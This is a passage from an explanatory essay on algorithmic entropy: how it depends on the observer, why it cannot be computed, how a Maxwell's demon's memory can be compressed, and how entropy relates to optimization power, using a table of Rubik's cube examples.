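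The proof assumes that a system's chance of moving to each cell depends only on the cell it is in now. It is an open question which real systems satisfy this, even approximately.

#### What remains of the observer

Algorithmic entropy depends on the computer that runs the programs. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even if translating between two computers took a 12-gigabyte program, the entropies defined by each would differ by at most 10^-12 J/K. That difference is negligible for a glass of water but not for a deck of cards, whose order takes only 226 bits to specify. Someone could also design a computer with the water's exact microstate built in, which would make its description very short. Ebtekar and Hutter exclude such machines by requiring a small processor, and say they have yet to make this argument rigorous. The division into cells is also a choice, though a much less personal one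 than the choice of variables.

There is also no general method for calculating K. Any program that outputs a state shows that the state's entropy is at most the program's length, but nobody can prove that a particular state has a large entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that an entropy must have this limitation. If an entropy had computable lower limits, a short program could search for a high-entropy state and print it. A reversible computer could then use that copy to clear the original, and the entropy would fall without a compensating increase elsewhere.

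### Compressing a demon's memory

Algorithmic entropy makes one difference that matters for optimizers. Daniel C, who worked with Ebtekar on these ideas, asks how a demon's remaining capacity, the blank part of its memory, could depend on what an outsider believes about that memory.

Suppose the memory has a million bits and the demon has filled 900,000 of them with a record of which side each molecule came from. An outsider who considers the record random would say that 100,000 bits are left. But if the molecules happened to come from the left and right in strict alternation, the demon can replace the record with an instruction to repeat "01" 450,000 times, which frees nearly the whole memory whether or not the outsider has noticed the pattern. Such a regular record is extremely unlikely for a gas in equilibrium, since fewer than one record in 2^m can be shortened by more than m bits. Compression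 therefore does not give demons a way around the second law.

If the record is incompressible and the outsider learns what it contains, the capacity of the demon and the outsider together increases, but the demon's own capacity does not. Daniel C explains that the outsider now has a copy of the record and can use it to clear the demon's memory with no minimum energy use. This is why the demon's capacity seems to increase when only the outsider's beliefs have changed.

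Ebtekar and Hutter describe an organism that lives on compressible text. Its memory holds 20 characters, at first five of data and 15 zeros. It swaps 12 of the zeros for 12 characters of clutter from its surroundings and copies its genome into the space this clears. Then it swaps its 17 characters of waste for the string "YummyAlphabetSoup" and compresses that to five characters, which leaves 15 zeros for the next round. The example involves no energy or temperature, only strings that are more or less compressible.

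### What a single entropy would settle

A unified entropy would change whether some claims about tidying are true. Mills's 10^20 toys do not lose 0.02 J/K of thermodynamic entropy when someone puts them back on the shelf. Under the algorithmic definition, however, the toys' positions are part of the state of the room, and shelving the toys shortens the description of that state by an equivalent amount. Mills's figure is then a real fall in entropy, though no thermometer or calorimeter would register it. The disagreement about toys and cards is largely about which variables to count.

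The claim that tidying works against the second law is no stronger under algorithmic entropy. Algorithmic entropy also has a second law, which applies to the room, the person and the person's memory together.

No single notion of entropy measures optimization either. One cube is too small for its algorithmic entropy to mean much, so a better example is a warehouse with a million cubes and someone who has a photograph of their scrambled positions. The table counts all positions equally and gives the entropy of the cubes without the photograph.

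| Task | Change in the cubes' algorithmic entropy | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a million scrambled cubes | −65 million bits | 65 million bits |
| Turn scrambled cubes into the photographed positions | About 0 | 65 million bits |
| Turn solved cubes into the photographed positions | +65 million bits | 65 million bits |

The three tasks have the same score because somebody wanted each result, but entropy falls in one, stays the same in another and rises in the third.

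The choice of reference measure is also still open. Physics supplies one candidate, phase volume, which is the right measure for asking what random molecular motion would do but does not settle which measure to use for a solved cube. Algorithmic information theory supplies another, which gives each state a probability of about 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the state. Under that measure, a warehouse of solved cubes is not improbable, because it is so easy to describe.

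Daniel C writes that entropy is meant to capture the capacity to do work, and that this is the same as the capacity to optimize. This is reasonable as a statement about limits. A demon with ten blank bits can move ten gas particles to one side of their box, and a demon with none cannot. But it takes the same ten bits to put the particles on the left as on the right. If the demon puts them all on the left, that counts as 10 bits of optimization for someone who wanted as many there as possible and 0 bits for someone who wanted them on the right.
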